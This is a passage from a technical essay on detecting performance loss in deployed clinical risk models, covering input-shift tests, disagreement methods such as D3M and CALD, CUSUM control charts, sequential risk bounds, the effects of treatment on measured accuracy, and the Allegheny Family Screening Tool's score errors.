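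The better argument for the test is that a hospital can use it to decide when to measure performance again. Correct answers are expensive if a radiologist has to supply them, and a test on the inputs costs almost nothing. The test can also show that an audit sample no longer matches the patient population. Suppose, in a variation on an example from Kore and colleagues, that 8% of a tool's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women. If the population is 90% men, 9.2% of alerts are wrong overall. If it changes to 90% women, 18.8% are wrong, but auditors who keep checking 90 men and 10 women will still report 9.2%. Kore and colleagues accept that a test for shift adds nothing to safety where correct answers are prompt and reliable.

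A monitor can also flag single unusual images for staff to inspect. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested this on 898 past chest X-rays from one British hospital trust. The monitor flagged 78, and about 90% of those had a visible quality problem, most often a badly positioned patient. The number flagged means little, because the method sets its threshold so that slightly under a tenth of images will exceed it, whatever their quality. The 90% figure is more informative, although the researchers counted implants as a quality problem and did not check whether the AI tools did worse on the flagged images. They had meant to include a second trust, but its monitoring data had passed the platform's 30-day limit and was no longer available.

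A model's confidence may be a better sign of lost performance than changes in its inputs. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that a large shift in pathology images came with no meaningful loss of performance, and that an index of the model's confidence tracked performance more closely. However, such an index could miss errors if the model is confident when it is wrong.

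### What no test on inputs can detect

Suppose the invented hospital adopts a treatment that halves every patient's risk of deteriorating, and the model's inputs do not record who receives it. The same kinds of patients arrive with the same test results, so the model gives them the same scores and still flags 100 of them. But only 25 patients a week now deteriorate, so about 20 flags are correct and precision drops from 40% to 20%. Black-box shift detection would still estimate that 5% of patients were deteriorating, because the number of flags has not changed.

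This is a pure concept shift, in which P(X) stays the same but P(Y|X) changes. No monitor can detect it without outcome data, and the proof is short.

1. A monitor without outcomes decides whether to raise an alarm from the inputs x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>m</sub>. It may also use the model's scores, its confidence or the predictions of other models, but it computes all of these from the inputs.
2. The probability of an alarm therefore depends only on how the inputs are distributed, that is, on P(X).
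3. A pure concept shift leaves P(X) as it was.
4. So the probability of an alarm is the same after the shift as before. A monitor that raises false alarms 5% of the time will "detect" the shift 5% of the time.

A larger sample or a better algorithm doesn't change this. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of it for models that rank shares, where no summary of scores computed from inputs can beat chance, and acknowledges that the underlying distinction is old.

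Solozobov checked the point on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. Changing only the outcomes had no effect on any of the monitor's four measures in any period. None of the measures uses outcomes, so this result was guaranteed. It confirms that the software works as intended but adds nothing to the proof. Changing the inputs raised the population stability index by as much as 1.84. Lenders often treat a value of 0.2 as cause for concern.

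Real concept shifts seldom leave the inputs unchanged. A treatment that prevents deterioration will probably also change later blood pressure readings, which are inputs. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that if a concept changes gradually, a monitor may be able to follow the intermediate stages without true labels, even where the first and last stages have the same inputs. But a hospital can't count on either kind of change in the inputs, and an alarm about the inputs wouldn't show that their relationship to outcomes had changed too. Detecting that takes at least some outcomes, which methods such as the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) try to use sparingly.

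### Disagreement between models

Even if a monitor can't detect concept shift without outcome data, it might still learn to ignore harmless changes in the inputs. The most developed attempts at this rely on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. These models' predictions mostly agree for patients similar to those in the training data, but may differ for unfamiliar patients. Such disagreement suggests that the training data only partly determines what the deployed model predicts for those patients.

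Detectron trains new models to disagree with the deployed one each time it tests a batch, so it needs continued access to the original training data. This is awkward when the data consists of patient records. D3M, a later method proposed in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), does the heavy computation beforehand.

1. **Train.** The developers build the model with a last stage that produces a range of plausible outputs for each patient. The average of that range gives the model's normal prediction, ȳ. Random draws from it give alternative predictions.
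2. **Calibrate.** Take m patients from data that resembles the training data but played no part in training. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for them. For each set k, calculate the share of patients for whom the alternative differs from the normal prediction: DisRate(k) = (number of patients with ŷ<sup>(k)</sup> ≠ ȳ) / m. Keep the largest of the 5,000 rates and call it φ.
3. **Repeat** this 1,000 times with different patients. The 1,000 values of φ show how much disagreement is normal.
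4. **Deploy.** Take m new patients, whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and calculate φ in the same way. Raise an alarm if it is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the stored values.

Suppose φ reaches 12% in only one in 20 calibration rounds. With α at 5%, a new batch with a φ of 19% would set off an alarm.

The theory behind D3M assumes that there is no concept shift. Under that assumption, if the deployed model makes more errors on the new patients, a perfectly accurate model would disagree with it more often than before. So as long as the family of alternatives includes an accurate model, there is an increase in disagreement to detect.

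The reverse claim, that disagreement implies harm, would keep false alarms down if it held, but the published argument for it fails. Let κ be an upper limit on how much any group's share of the patients has risen or fallen, and let ε be the error rate on the old data. Nguyen and colleagues show that disagreement implies harm if the disagreement rate between two models rises by at least 2(κ + ε). But the patients on whom the two models disagree are themselves a group, so their share can rise by at most κ, and the condition cannot be met if the population has changed at all. D3M's guarantee against false alarms therefore covers only shifts that cause no extra disagreement, and some harmless shifts may well cause it.

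The method can also miss a harmful shift. If the original model is poorly trained, the alternatives may disagree with it as much on familiar patients as on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when this happens, D3M detects harm about as often as it raises false alarms, no matter how much data it has.

The evidence for D3M therefore comes from experiments. Three of them used shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from other hospitals, a new set of everyday photographs, and lymph-node slides from another hospital. The table gives the share of harmful batches that each method detected with 50 cases per batch and α at 10%.

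| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

With 10 cases per batch, D3M detected 38%, 40% and 89% of batches on the three datasets. With 200, it detected at least 99% on all three. With 50, it detected more than both of the shift tests in the table but less than Detectron on two of the three datasets, though unlike Detectron it does not need the training data. Another shift test, which trains a second model to tell old records from new, detected more than any of these methods on heart disease (98%) but only 4% of the photograph batches.

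These figures are somewhat favorable to D3M. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. A hospital could apply the same filter, since the filter needs no shifted data. But the researchers also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shift, which nobody can do for a shift that has not happened yet. Even among the selected runs, the detection rate for heart disease at 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

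The most relevant experiment used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with about 900 features each, including laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients admitted up to mid-2017 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, even during the pandemic, and D3M raised few alarms while other methods raised more.

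The researchers also trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and D3M raised the alarm, but so did every other method. The shift was easy to detect because the death rate was 7.8% in the older group and 0.8% in the younger. On this evidence, which comes from a single dataset, D3M's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms over the years.

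### How many alarms are false

*When to Trust a PFN* (November 2026) tests more broadly whether such monitors can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. It compares a new disagreement method, CALD, with 15 other signals on 14 datasets, seven with a harmful shift and seven with a harmless one. CALD briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict its own predictions on the new cases while staying correct on old cases with known answers. If the model can do both easily, the new cases are probably unlike the old ones, and CALD raises an alarm.

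Each method's threshold allowed a false alarm rate of about 5% on data with no shift. The table shows results averaged over the seven datasets of each kind, with batches of 128 cases. TabICL and TabPFN are the two models tested.

| Method | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Black-box shift detection | 88% | 53% |
| The model's confidence in its top answer | 95% | 55% |
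| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

MMD detects nearly every harmful shift mainly because it detects nearly every shift, harmful or not. CALD with TabICL has the best balance of detections and false alarms in the table, but it still raises an alarm on more than 40% of harmless batches. The model's plain confidence, which requires no extra computation, detects just as many harmful shifts with somewhat more false alarms.

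The difficulty lies partly in where to draw the line between harmful and harmless shifts. On a bank-marketing dataset, accuracy dropped by 4.4 points, just under the 4.8-point limit for a harmless shift, and CALD almost always raised an alarm. Many banks would want to know about a drop that large. A census dataset is a fairer test because accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. MMD, black-box shift detection and the confidence signal raised an alarm every time, and CALD never did.

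*When to Trust a PFN* also explains why no monitor of this type can be perfect. A model's accuracy depends only on how many of the new cases fall where it makes mistakes. If a hospital admits more patients from one group and fewer from another, and the model handles both groups well, its accuracy stays the same. The monitor may still respond to the change in inputs because, without outcomes, it has no information about where the model makes mistakes.

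CALD's guarantees do not cover pure label shift, concept shift or engineering errors such as a broken data feed. The comparison also leaves out D3M and Detectron. Rahul Krishnan of the University of Toronto co-authored the papers on all three disagreement methods, so a direct comparison by an outside group would be especially useful to a hospital choosing among them.

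## Tracking performance against known outcomes

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can compare them with the model's predictions to measure its performance directly. This can reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and it avoids alarms about new kinds of patients whom the model handles well. For each patient who deteriorated, the invented hospital would need to record whether the model had flagged them beforehand. To keep the arithmetic simple, we first assume that the flags don't affect treatment, as in a silent trial.

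### Control charts

In a normal week the model catches 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate, but the number varies by chance. If the model has an 80% chance of catching each patient, the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8 patients. The broken laboratory feed lowers the number caught to 30, a fall of about 3.5 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a weekly number that low about once in 20 years.

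Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend that hospitals monitor models with control charts, which factories have long used to separate real changes from ordinary variation. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, tests each week's result separately and usually raises an alarm at three standard deviations from the normal value, which here means 31 catches or fewer. After the feed breaks, the chart has about a two-in-three chance of raising an alarm in the first week.

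A small but lasting fall is harder to see in single weeks. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the shortfalls instead. The version that Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, tested in 2024 keeps one sum for rises and one for falls. The sum for falls is:

S<sub>lo</sub>(i) = max(0, S<sub>lo</sub>(i − 1) + μ<sub>0</sub> − K − x<sub>i</sub>)

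Here x<sub>i</sub> is the result in week i and μ<sub>0</sub> is the normal average. Only shortfalls larger than an allowance, K, add to the sum. A good week reduces the sum, but never below zero, so good results from last year can't offset bad ones now. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, H. K is commonly set to half a standard deviation and H to four, which for the invented hospital are 1.4 and 11.3 patients.

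| Week | Patients caught | 40 − 1.4 − caught | S<sub>lo</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 (feed breaks) | 31 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 29 | 9.6 | 17.8 (alarm) |

For a fault this large, the CUSUM chart is no faster than the Shewhart chart, but it is faster when the average catch falls from 40 to 38. The CUSUM chart would then take between three and four months to raise an alarm, while the Shewhart chart would take about a year.

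The hospital may not want that second alarm, though, because 38 catches is a sensitivity of 76%, well within its tolerance of 10 percentage points. It can raise K to 5, the number of extra missed patients it will accept each week. A run of weeks with about 38 catches would then rarely set off an alarm, and a run with 30 catches would set one off in the third week instead of the second.

A fixed target can also mislead when the mix of patients changes. In their chest X-ray study, Luis and colleagues therefore used details such as age and sex to estimate the chance that the AI tool would report a given finding on each scan. Their chart adds to the sum when the tool reports the finding and subtracts when it doesn't, and they tuned it to detect a doubling of the odds. If the expected chance is 10%, doubling the odds raises it to 18%, so a positive result adds ln(0.18/0.10), or about 0.6, and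 a negative one adds ln(0.82/0.90), or about −0.1. They charted the tool's outputs, but the same adjustment works for its errors.

### How quickly a chart responds

The most recent test of CUSUM on a medical model is *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, July 2026). It used a model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms from the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset. When the researchers introduced an abrupt drift of 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected it after an average of 5 days, with about 293 days between false alarms. At an average of 40 cases a day, they expect almost no false alarms in a 60-day period.

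Those 5 days are the delay in detecting a change in the test negativity rate, the share of examinations that the model calls negative. This rate is practical to track because calculating it doesn't require knowing who has cancer. But like the number of flags at the invented hospital, it can stay the same when the model gets worse. The hospital's model still flagged 100 patients per week after the laboratory feed broke.

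In the group's 2024 experiment, the researchers gave the model 100 mammography examinations a day from a set of 12,800 known to be free of cancer. After 60 days, they passed the images through a noise-removing filter for another 60 days. The filter raised the model's specificity, the share of cancer-free examinations that it correctly calls negative, from 83.7% to 87.6%, a change of about 1.5 standard deviations. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with each of four settings of K and H, both measured in standard deviations.

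| K | H | Average delay (days) | Average time between false alarms (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 | No false alarms |

A few more days of delay greatly reduces false alarms. The figure of 14,979 days is only a rough estimate, because it is based on about four false alarms in 60,000 days (1,000 runs of 60 days each).

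The change in this experiment was also an improvement, and none of the women had cancer, so the experiment doesn't show how soon the chart would detect missed cancers. Detecting those would take much longer because cases are rare. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a clinic that examines 100 women a day sees one case every two days on average.

Smaller changes also take longer to detect. In one simulation, Prathapan and colleagues drew values of a performance measure at random from a bell curve and lowered the average from 0.86 to 0.83, or 0.6 standard deviations. The detection delay ranged from about 27 days with the most sensitive settings to 424 with the strictest. They then repeated the test with the AUROC of a trained classifier, which fell by the same amount. The delays were similar, but with one of the stricter settings false alarms came every 1,038 days instead of every 8,197. A hospital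 would therefore benefit from testing its settings on its own past data. Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a tool developed at the FDA that calculates the settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the resulting delay.

Every such chart needs a start-up period in which the model is working properly, to establish the normal average and its variation. If the model is already failing during that period, its poor performance becomes the baseline.

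### Calibration over time

At the invented hospital, the new treatment halves every patient's risk, so the model's predicted risks are now twice as high as they should be. A chart of sensitivity would miss this, because the model still flags 80% of the patients who deteriorate.

Suppose the average predicted risk is 40% among the 100 flagged patients and 1.1% among the other 900. Both figures were correct before the treatment arrived, but the true rates are now 20% and 0.56%. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues summarise such gaps with two measures. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each group, which is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.54, or about 2.5 percentage points. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 20 points. The average is small because most patients are in the low-risk group, where the gap is small, even though the predictions are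 badly wrong for the patients whom the staff act on.

Calculating these measures once a year would leave a long gap between checks. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a system by Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues that compares predictions with outcomes continuously. In outline, it works like this:

1. Maintain a calibration curve, which gives the observed frequency of the outcome at each level of predicted risk.
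2. Each time an outcome arrives, adjust the curve slightly toward it. Older patients gradually lose their influence.
3. Record the gap between the patient's predicted risk and the curve.
4. Keep a window of recent gaps. If the gaps in the newer part are clearly larger than those in the older part, raise an alarm and drop the older part.

The patients left in the window are mostly those who arrived after the change, so the hospital can use their records to update the model. The system detected calibration drift accurately in its developers' simulations and case studies. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, a study of radiology data, notes that window-based methods tend to be worse than CUSUM at detecting small, gradual shifts.

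How often a model needs checking depends partly on its type. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compared several types of model that predict death or acute kidney injury. All of them lost calibration over time and overpredicted more as the outcomes became rarer. Regression models needed more frequent checks and updates than machine learning models.

### Checking every week without extra false alarms

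If a hospital repeats an ordinary test at the 5% level every week as outcomes accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm keeps growing. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* by recalculating an ordinary confidence bound at 100 points in a growing dataset. They had set the error rate at 10%, but the share of runs with at least one error soon exceeded that. A Bonferroni correction fixes this but detects fewer real changes, because it ignores that successive tests share most of their data.

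Their alternative keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level δ, no matter how often anyone checks. It also includes a tolerance, ε<sub>tol</sub>. The hypothetical hospital could monitor the miss rate, the share of deteriorating patients the model fails to flag.

1. From past patients, calculate an upper bound U on the model's original miss rate.
2. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound L<sub>t</sub> on the average miss rate since monitoring began. This bound has to hold at all times at once, so it is wider than an ordinary one.
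3. Raise an alarm if L<sub>t</sub> > U + ε<sub>tol</sub>.

Suppose the miss rate has stayed within the tolerance, so the current average is at most the original rate plus ε<sub>tol</sub>. If both bounds are correct, L<sub>t</sub> is at most the current average and the original rate is at most U, so L<sub>t</sub> is at most U + ε<sub>tol</sub>. A false alarm is therefore possible only if at least one bound is wrong. If each has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This requires the cases to be independent, but it holds for any type of shift.

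The guarantee makes the test slower. With 1,000 past patients and an original miss rate of 20%, U would be about 22.5%, so with a tolerance of 10 points the lower bound has to exceed 32.5%. The broken feed raises the miss rate to 40%, but even an ordinary, one-off 95% bound would need about 115 deteriorating patients to exceed 32.5%. That takes more than two weeks, and the wider bound required by the guarantee would take longer.

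A fault that appears late is a bigger problem, because L<sub>t</sub> is a bound on the average since monitoring began. After 50 weeks with a miss rate of 20%, it would take another 50 weeks at 40% to bring the average up to 30%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ time points before a false alarm. For weekly tests with δ at 5%, that is only 20 weeks. To guarantee five years, the hospital would have to set δ at about 0.4%, and each test would need more evidence to raise an alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents another method, which detects harmful changes faster when the loss of performance is larger.

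In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a model on handwritten digits altered in several ways, and set the tolerance at a 10-point rise in the error rate. Of these changes, only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate by more than that. To a person, this looks like the mildest change, so an engineer judging by eye might have worried about the wrong ones.

All these methods need a steady supply of true outcomes, although *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* extends the test to combine a few true labels with many predicted ones.

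### Outcomes that arrive late

When a model predicts readmission within 30 days, this week's predictions can't all be checked for a month. If the hospital used results as they came in, readmissions would be overrepresented, because it learns of a readmission on the day it happens but must wait the full 30 days to confirm that a patient was not readmitted.

When outcomes take a long time to arrive, an earlier outcome can be monitored as a substitute. For example, Feng and colleagues suggest that a hospital could check a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at 5 days. They argue that the substitute doesn't have to meet the standards of a drug trial, because a false alarm does much less harm than a wrong conclusion about a treatment. That is reasonable, but a change that affects only later deaths would still go unnoticed until the 30-day results arrived. Experts can also label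 a sample of cases early, though this takes up their time.

Even a label that arrives promptly may lack important information. In the German study, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues took the labels for sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge. The codes don't record when the condition began, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an alert came before or after onset. They therefore couldn't have used these labels to detect that a model had started to give its warnings too late to be useful.

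### Small groups of patients

Suppose a fault affects only a group with 5 deteriorating patients a week. The model used to catch 4 of them and now catches 3, the same fall from 80% to 60% as before. The number caught each week has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the fall is only slightly larger than ordinary weekly variation. The overall figure drops from 40 catches to 39, which no one would notice.

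A CUSUM chart for this group alone, with the usual settings, would have K at about 0.5 and H at about 3.6. If there are 3 catches every week, each week adds 4 − 0.5 − 3 = 0.5 to the sum, which passes 3.6 in the eighth week. When the weekly count varies by chance, the average delay is also about eight weeks, compared with two for the whole hospital.

The chart would raise a false alarm about once in six years. If the hospital ran a similar chart for each of 20 groups, the charts would together produce a false alarm about every 15 weeks. Higher limits would reduce false alarms but lengthen delays in detection.

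*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) used simulations of a readmission model to compare three things a hospital could monitor. The first was average predictive value, meaning how often the model's positive and negative predictions are correct. The second was predictive value within chosen groups. The third was whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group, as when patients given a 90% risk were readmitted only 70% of the time.

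Either of the first two methods could detect a fault sooner, depending on how widespread the fault was and whether it matched one of the chosen groups. Checking for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful of the methods that allowed for the effects of treatment, particularly when the fault was small or affected few patients. However, an alarm from this method is hard to interpret, because it may mean only that the model was always slightly miscalibrated for some small group.

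### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Hospitals use these models so that staff will act on the flags, which undermines the assumption that flags don't affect treatment. If a nurse treats a flagged patient early and the patient recovers, the records show a false alarm even though the prediction may have been right.

Suppose nothing is wrong with the invented hospital's model and staff treat all 100 flagged patients each week. Without treatment, 40 of them would deteriorate. The measured performance depends on how many of those 40 cases the treatment prevents.

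| Cases prevented among flagged patients | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Unflagged patients who deteriorate | Measured precision | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 40% | 80% |
| Half | 20 | 10 | 20% | 67% |
| Nine in ten | 4 | 10 | 4% | 29% |

The model is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, it helps to save 36 patients a week from deteriorating, but its measured performance makes it look almost useless. A CUSUM chart based on results from the silent trial would raise an alarm soon after the hospital turned the flags on. Feng and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that more effective models will seem to deteriorate faster.

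A similar bias arises when a model's output affects who gets a definitive test. If only patients with a positive result have a biopsy, the hospital may never learn about many of the cancers the model missed, and the model's sensitivity will look too high.

A separate chart of the patients the model missed would be a rough way to tell a failing model from a successful treatment. In the table, ten unflagged patients deteriorate each week whether or not treatment works, but the broken laboratory feed raised that number to 20. The chart would be less useful if staff also treated many unflagged patients whom they were worried about.

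A more formal approach is to monitor only patients who receive no extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a simple average over these patients is misleading, because most of them have low predicted risks. They compare untreated patients with others at the same predicted risk instead. In its simplest form, their chart adds up the differences between outcomes and expected risks:

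C(t) = max<sub>t′</sub> |Σ (Y<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>)|, summed over untreated patients from t′ to t

Y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if patient i has the outcome and 0 if not, and p<sub>i</sub> is the risk expected from earlier patients with the same prediction. The maximum is over all possible starting points t′ because nobody knows when a change began. The researchers set the limit by simulating many histories in which nothing changes and choosing a value that the maximum exceeds in only a small share of them.

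The method is valid if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would do without treatment. This fails if a nurse treats a patient because they look grey and sweaty, and the record doesn't mention it. The second condition allows for such judgements as long as their effect stays constant. Suppose 40% of all flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, but only 20% of those the nurses leave untreated do. If the gap stays at 20 points, a fall from 20% to 10% among untreated patients means the rate for all flagged patients has also fallen, from 40% to 30%. If the nurses lose faith in the model and rely more on their own judgement, the gap changes and can hide the fall.

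Feng and colleagues tested the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, and the researchers counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, and the researchers accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. The delay was several months, even though this outcome is known soon after surgery. The alarm could not identify the cause, because the anesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs and the pandemic had changed who had surgery and how healthy they were.

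Inverse weighting is another correction, which makes each untreated patient stand for similar patients who were treated. If staff treat four in five flagged patients, 20 of the 100 remain untreated, and each counts five times. If 8 of the 20 deteriorate, the estimated precision is 8 × 5 = 40 out of 100, the correct figure. The 2023 study by Feng and colleagues builds this into a CUSUM chart:

C(t) = max<sub>τ</sub> Σ (c − D<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub>), summed over flagged patients from τ to t

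Here c is the lowest acceptable precision, and D<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the patient was untreated and deteriorated, and 0 otherwise. This time p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that staff leave such a patient untreated. Unless the hospital assigns treatment at random, it has to estimate p<sub>i</sub> after the model goes live but before monitoring starts. It also has to assume that the records include everything relevant that influenced the staff, which it can't verify.

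In the simulations, a chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a fault that affected every patient, though partly because measured precision had already fallen when the model went live. In other settings it was among the slowest. Randomly assigned treatment sped up detection in some settings and slowed it in others. These results come from one simulated readmission model. Feng and colleagues noted in 2022 that very few studies had tested continuous monitoring on real streams of medical data.

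Neither correction works if staff treat nearly every flagged patient. If they treat 99 of 100, the one untreated patient counts 100 times, and the estimated precision is either 0% or 100%. This becomes more likely as staff come to trust the model more.

The statistically cleanest solution is to withhold the model's output for a random selection of patients. If the invented hospital withheld one flag in ten, staff would not be told about 10 flagged patients a week, of whom about 4 would deteriorate. A fall in precision from 40% to 30% would mean one fewer of these patients deteriorating each week, a change that would take months to detect. If treatment prevents half of these cases, about two patients a week would deteriorate in the meantime because nobody had seen the flag.

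## Relying on the people who decide each case

A chart of outcomes may need weeks of data to show that a model has gone wrong, but a nurse who finds a flagged patient sitting up and eating lunch can dismiss the flag at once. If staff reliably caught such errors, slow monitoring would matter much less.

*To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes the ideal as appropriate reliance, in which people follow a model on the cases it handles at least as well as they do and use their own judgement on the rest. A shift makes this harder because staff learn from experience how far to trust a model, and that experience is then out of date.

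### What a reviewer can correct

The best argument for case review is that the reviewer may have information that the model's inputs leave out. A social worker on the phone, for example, can hear how frightened the caller sounds. That information helps from the first case, before outcomes are known or there is any trend for a monitor to detect. It can also help with a pure concept shift, which no test on inputs can detect. If a new treatment has halved the risk of deterioration, the doctor who prescribed it knows which of the flagged patients are taking it.

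The usual objection to relying on people is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no flag, and errors of commission, in which they act on a flag that is wrong. People can also ignore a model that is right because they have seen it make mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

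Even reviewers who avoid both biases can correct only the cases that reach them. Suppose the invented hospital's nurses check all 100 flags a week, and dismiss half of the wrong ones and one in ten of the right ones. In a normal week, 40 flags are right and 60 are wrong, so the nurses dismiss 30 wrong flags and 4 right ones, and treat 36 of the 50 patients who would deteriorate. After the laboratory feed breaks, 30 flags are right and 70 are wrong, so they dismiss 35 wrong flags and 3 right ones, and treat 27 of the 50. Their checks prevent more wasted effort than before, but can't help the ten extra patients the model misses, because those patients are never flagged.

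A reviewer also needs a source of information other than the one that failed. A doctor who checks a patient's risk in the electronic record will find the same false normal result that caused the model's error. And no one on a single ward would see enough missed patients to notice a pattern.

### A fault in Allegheny County's risk scores

The child welfare agency whose staff received miscalculated scores is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Its hotline staff, known as call workers or call screeners, decide whether to send a report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation, which is called screening it in. Since August 2016 they have used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide.

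The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains how the first version worked. It used more than 100 facts about each child on a report, from records of child welfare, mental health treatment, jail bookings and other services. One model estimated the risk that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated. A second estimated the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Each estimate became a score from 1 to 20, and the call worker saw only the highest score either model gave any child on the report.

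If the removal model gave any child a score of 18 or more, the report received a "mandatory" flag, but a supervisor could overrule it. In the first full year, staff investigated only 63% of the reports with such a score. They also investigated about 30% of those with the lowest scores.

The fault was in the database queries that ran during the call. Some of them returned zero when the true figure was higher, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. The researchers later obtained corrected scores and compared them with the ones the call workers had seen. The comparison isn't perfect, because some facts, such as who the alleged perpetrator is, can legitimately change after the call.

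The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalysed the case in 2022 with more robust statistics. This later paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, covered 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. It excluded reports that call workers had no choice about, such as those the law requires the county to investigate. The table shows how many reports had a wrong score or a wrong flag.

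| | Score too low | Score correct | Score too high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag due and shown | 333 | 498 | 60 | 891 |
| Flag due but missing | 1,682 | 223 | 53 | 1,958 |
| No flag due, none shown | 3,820 | 1,730 | 2,506 | 8,056 |
| Flag shown by mistake | 1 | 7 | 33 | 41 |
| **Total** | 5,836 | 2,458 | 2,652 | 10,946 |

Fewer than a quarter of the scores were correct, though most of the others were close. Just over half were too low, as one would expect if the software was losing parts of families' histories. The flags suffered more than the scores. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 69% didn't, while only 41 reports had a flag they shouldn't have had. (A flag could be missing even if the score was right, because the flag depended on the removal model alone.)

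### How the call workers responded

The staff paid some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 77% of the reports that should have been flagged, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, staff chose not to investigate 34% of all flagged reports and 43% of those with a mistaken flag. Staff were right to override mistaken flags more often, but the difference is small and the evidence for it is weak. The reanalysis counted 41 mistaken flags, so the 43% rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

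There is much more data on scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. The investigators couldn't see the scores, so the scores can't have influenced them directly.

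The reanalysis compared reports with the same corrected score and found that the odds of investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. For example, if call workers would have investigated half of the correctly scored reports, they would have investigated 63% of the underestimated ones. Correcting the error does not by itself explain this difference, because call workers who did only that would have treated the two groups alike. Something else about the underestimated cases must have worried them.

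The fault probably affected riskier families more. A query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family whose true count is zero, but it could cause the largest errors for families with the longest histories. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from other facts about the case, which confirms that the errors were not random. They also found that families whose risk was underestimated, once investigated, had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened.

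The study therefore shows that call workers used information other than the score, and often used it well. It can't show how many children the fault harmed, because nobody knows what staff would have decided about the same families if they had seen the correct score. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the fault, so they couldn't tell which earlier reports it would have affected.

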